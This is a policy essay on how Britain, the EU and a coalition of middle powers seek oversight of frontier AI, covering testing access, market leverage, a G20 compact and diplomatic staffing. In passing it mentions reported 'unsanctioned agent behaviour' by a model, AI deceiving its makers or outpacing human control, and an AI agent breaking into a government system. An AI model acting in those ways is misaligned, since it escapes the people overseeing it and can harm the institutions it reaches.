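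The claim that the policy was settled is hard to reconcile with earlier events. The institute had early access to Mythos in April and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the White House reversed its ban, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cited The Telegraph. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

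American companies or the US government could end the access again. A company can decline to provide it. The White House can ask the company to wait, and even a short wait may amount to a refusal. If American testers used all 30 days of early access that Trump's June order allows, and the British had to go second, the British would have no time left unless the company postponed its launch. The Commerce Department can also forbid access, as it did for all foreigners in June.

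Burnham's officials have told developers that Britain expects "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*, and have threatened legislation. A British law could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it could not override an American export control. A company that could not comply with both would have to keep the model out of Britain. The institute's best protection is probably its usefulness to Washington, whose own testing centre has far less money. British tests would be less useful to Washington if Congress funded that centre properly.

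### From safety to security

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, sees the change as alignment with American priorities and stresses that safety, unlike security, also covers unintended harm to individuals and society. The institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to unequal outcomes. The technology secretary at the time questioned whether its staff should study bias and freedom of expression.

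Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, concludes that the British and American institutes now look only at security risks. But the British institute has since published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), its two directors also briefed Burnham on the danger that AI could outpace human control, which could happen without a malicious actor. The institute seems to have moved away from social harms while continuing to work on loss of control.

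The new name may have helped Britain keep its access, since some Republicans distrust the term "AI safety". But Washington restricted that access in September 2026.

### The argument for engaging Beijing

A country with working relations on both sides can also act as an intermediary. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) made this case as David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, left for China. Singer argued that neither Britain nor China wanted terrorists to build a biological weapon with AI, or a powerful system to deceive its makers. China's leaders had begun to link AI safety to national security, and they often praised Britain's summit at Bletchley, to which Britain had invited them.

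Singer recommended that Britain and China discuss the statement that Chinese and Western scientists had signed in Venice a month earlier. The signatories called for emergency planning, verification research and a framework for halting models that reach certain levels of risk. Singer would leave other subjects out of the talks, such as China's requirement that AI-generated content reflect "core socialist values". He also wanted Britain to check whether any technical exchange might improve Chinese AI.

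Britain and China held an AI dialogue in May 2025, but the case for Britain acting as a bridge between Washington and Beijing has weakened since the two began their own talks. It would strengthen again if a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs stopped those talks. Acting as a bridge also conflicts with Britain's role in testing American models. As its AI Security Institute sees more of America's secret models, Washington will grow more nervous about the institute's staff comparing methods with Chinese testers.

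### The Burnham government

Ed Miliband succeeded Yvette Cooper as Foreign Secretary on 20 July 2026, two weeks after her essay comparing AI with Hiroshima. In his September speech to the Security Council (published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office), he asked for rigorous testing, more openness from companies and stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks. He said governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government". Five days later he listed AI with the climate crisis among new threats to the world order (Miliband, 2026, *Ed Miliband addresses party conference for first time as Foreign Secretary*).

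At the UN on 22 September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham also used his speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, but gave no details, according to Stan's *Rise to this moment* (2026). If Britain relies on the United States for its defences, it will have less freedom as a broker to press the US government.

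On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

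The second and third could become real obligations, with a deadline for reporting incidents and a right of entry for inspectors. The first describes an unsolved research problem, and a government could sign the fourth without doing anything. The G20 also works by consensus, so Trump could block a strong text. Burnham admits that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. In the meantime, he has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit in mid-December.

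### The European Union's market

The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its population without developers' consent, and it can fine companies that break them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company earns €40 million a year in Europe. If Europe requires tests that cost €15 million, the company will comply and keep €25 million. If Europe demands a worldwide delay that costs €60 million, the company will give up the European market. Conditions on market access can therefore secure testing and disclosure more easily than they can slow development.

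Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wants the EU to use this power now. He argues that society is losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he calls on the EU and the American government to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or of fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

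His point about speed is persuasive, because enforcing an existing law takes less time than negotiating a treaty. The threat of prison is less persuasive, because a European court would need an American executive within its reach. Britain's arrangement can reveal dangers earlier than rules on sales, which do not cover what happens inside a company, but it depends on companies' consent, which the EU's rules do not require.

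### A coalition of middle powers

The broadest attempt at joint action is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carried the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the countries. The call makes three demands:

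- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region to gain expertise.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

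Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers that model but would consider placing the institution outside the UN, so that people do not reject it because of the UN label. Støre hopes that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency will take up the subject, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

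The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call for global oversight of frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and defines no thresholds. The proposed institution would also depend on outsiders for its most important information, because if an American model crossed a threshold, only its developer and perhaps the US government would know.

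Joint action could be stronger if the signatories used their markets together. Suppose independent testing costs a developer 12 units, and four countries will each bar untested models. The developer's sales are worth 6 in Germany, 4 in Canada, 3 in Australia and 2 in Singapore. No country could compel the developer alone, but together they put 15 at risk, so it agrees to testing. If Germany or Canada dropped out, the remaining three would put at most 11 at risk and the developer would refuse, so Washington could block the requirement by winning over either one.

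The United States would have several ways to apply pressure. It could restrict access to American models, which matters more as hospitals and power companies come to rely on them, or to chips, whose export it already licenses. It could also use military protection as leverage. Eleven of the 20 countries belong to NATO, and a government that worries about Russia will hesitate to quarrel with the United States over AI. All eleven signed the statement anyway, but it is not binding, so their signatures are only weak evidence that they would resist American pressure.

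Britain's decision not to sign illustrates the problem. The former cabinet minister Darren Jones called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". According to Hughes, Jones thought the government wanted to stay in step with Washington partly because of the institute's special access. He thought Britain could sign and then broker an agreement with the United States. The White House restored the institute's access about three weeks after Britain declined to sign. Nobody has shown that the two were connected, but British ministers would have had good reason to be careful.

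Smaller steps are bringing the two camps closer. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to share testing methods between their AI bodies and to look for ways their initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway will make frontier AI safety its main theme when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. The group's ministers have also adopted a joint statement on relying too heavily on a few digital providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

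### What a foreign ministry needs

Under the British-Norwegian agreement, Britain's business department and Norway's digital ministry handle coordination. They understand the technology better than diplomats do, but they do not manage alliances. If the United States linked access to AI models with defence or trade, weighing all three together would be the foreign ministries' job.

A country can appoint an **envoy** so that other governments and companies have one person to call. Denmark appointed a technology ambassador in 2017 to deal with Silicon Valley. The envoy needs a written mandate from the head of government, or the business, defence and science ministries may each tell foreign partners something different. The post should also outlast a change of minister, unlike the American post, which lapsed in 2025.

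**Technical staff** let the ministry judge what others tell it. A few people on loan from the testing body could explain why two countries gave the same model different scores, or whether a proposed threshold would have any effect. They would also help if a foreign company's AI agent broke into a government system, because diplomats would have to question the company as well as its government.

Companies share unreleased models with testing institutes because they trust the testers to keep secrets, and they may stop if diplomats use the results in bargaining. A sensible rule would be for an institute to share its general findings about risks with diplomats but keep details of particular models to itself, except in an emergency. Countries without an institute could arrange to receive findings from a partner country's institute, which Burnham's offer might make possible.

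The budget for AI safety diplomacy can be modest. Suppose a ministry employs an envoy, six diplomats and four technical specialists at £150,000 each, including overheads, and spends another £2 million on travel and on training testers in partner countries. The total is about £3.7 million a year. By comparison, Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the government's summary of that spending does not mention diplomacy.
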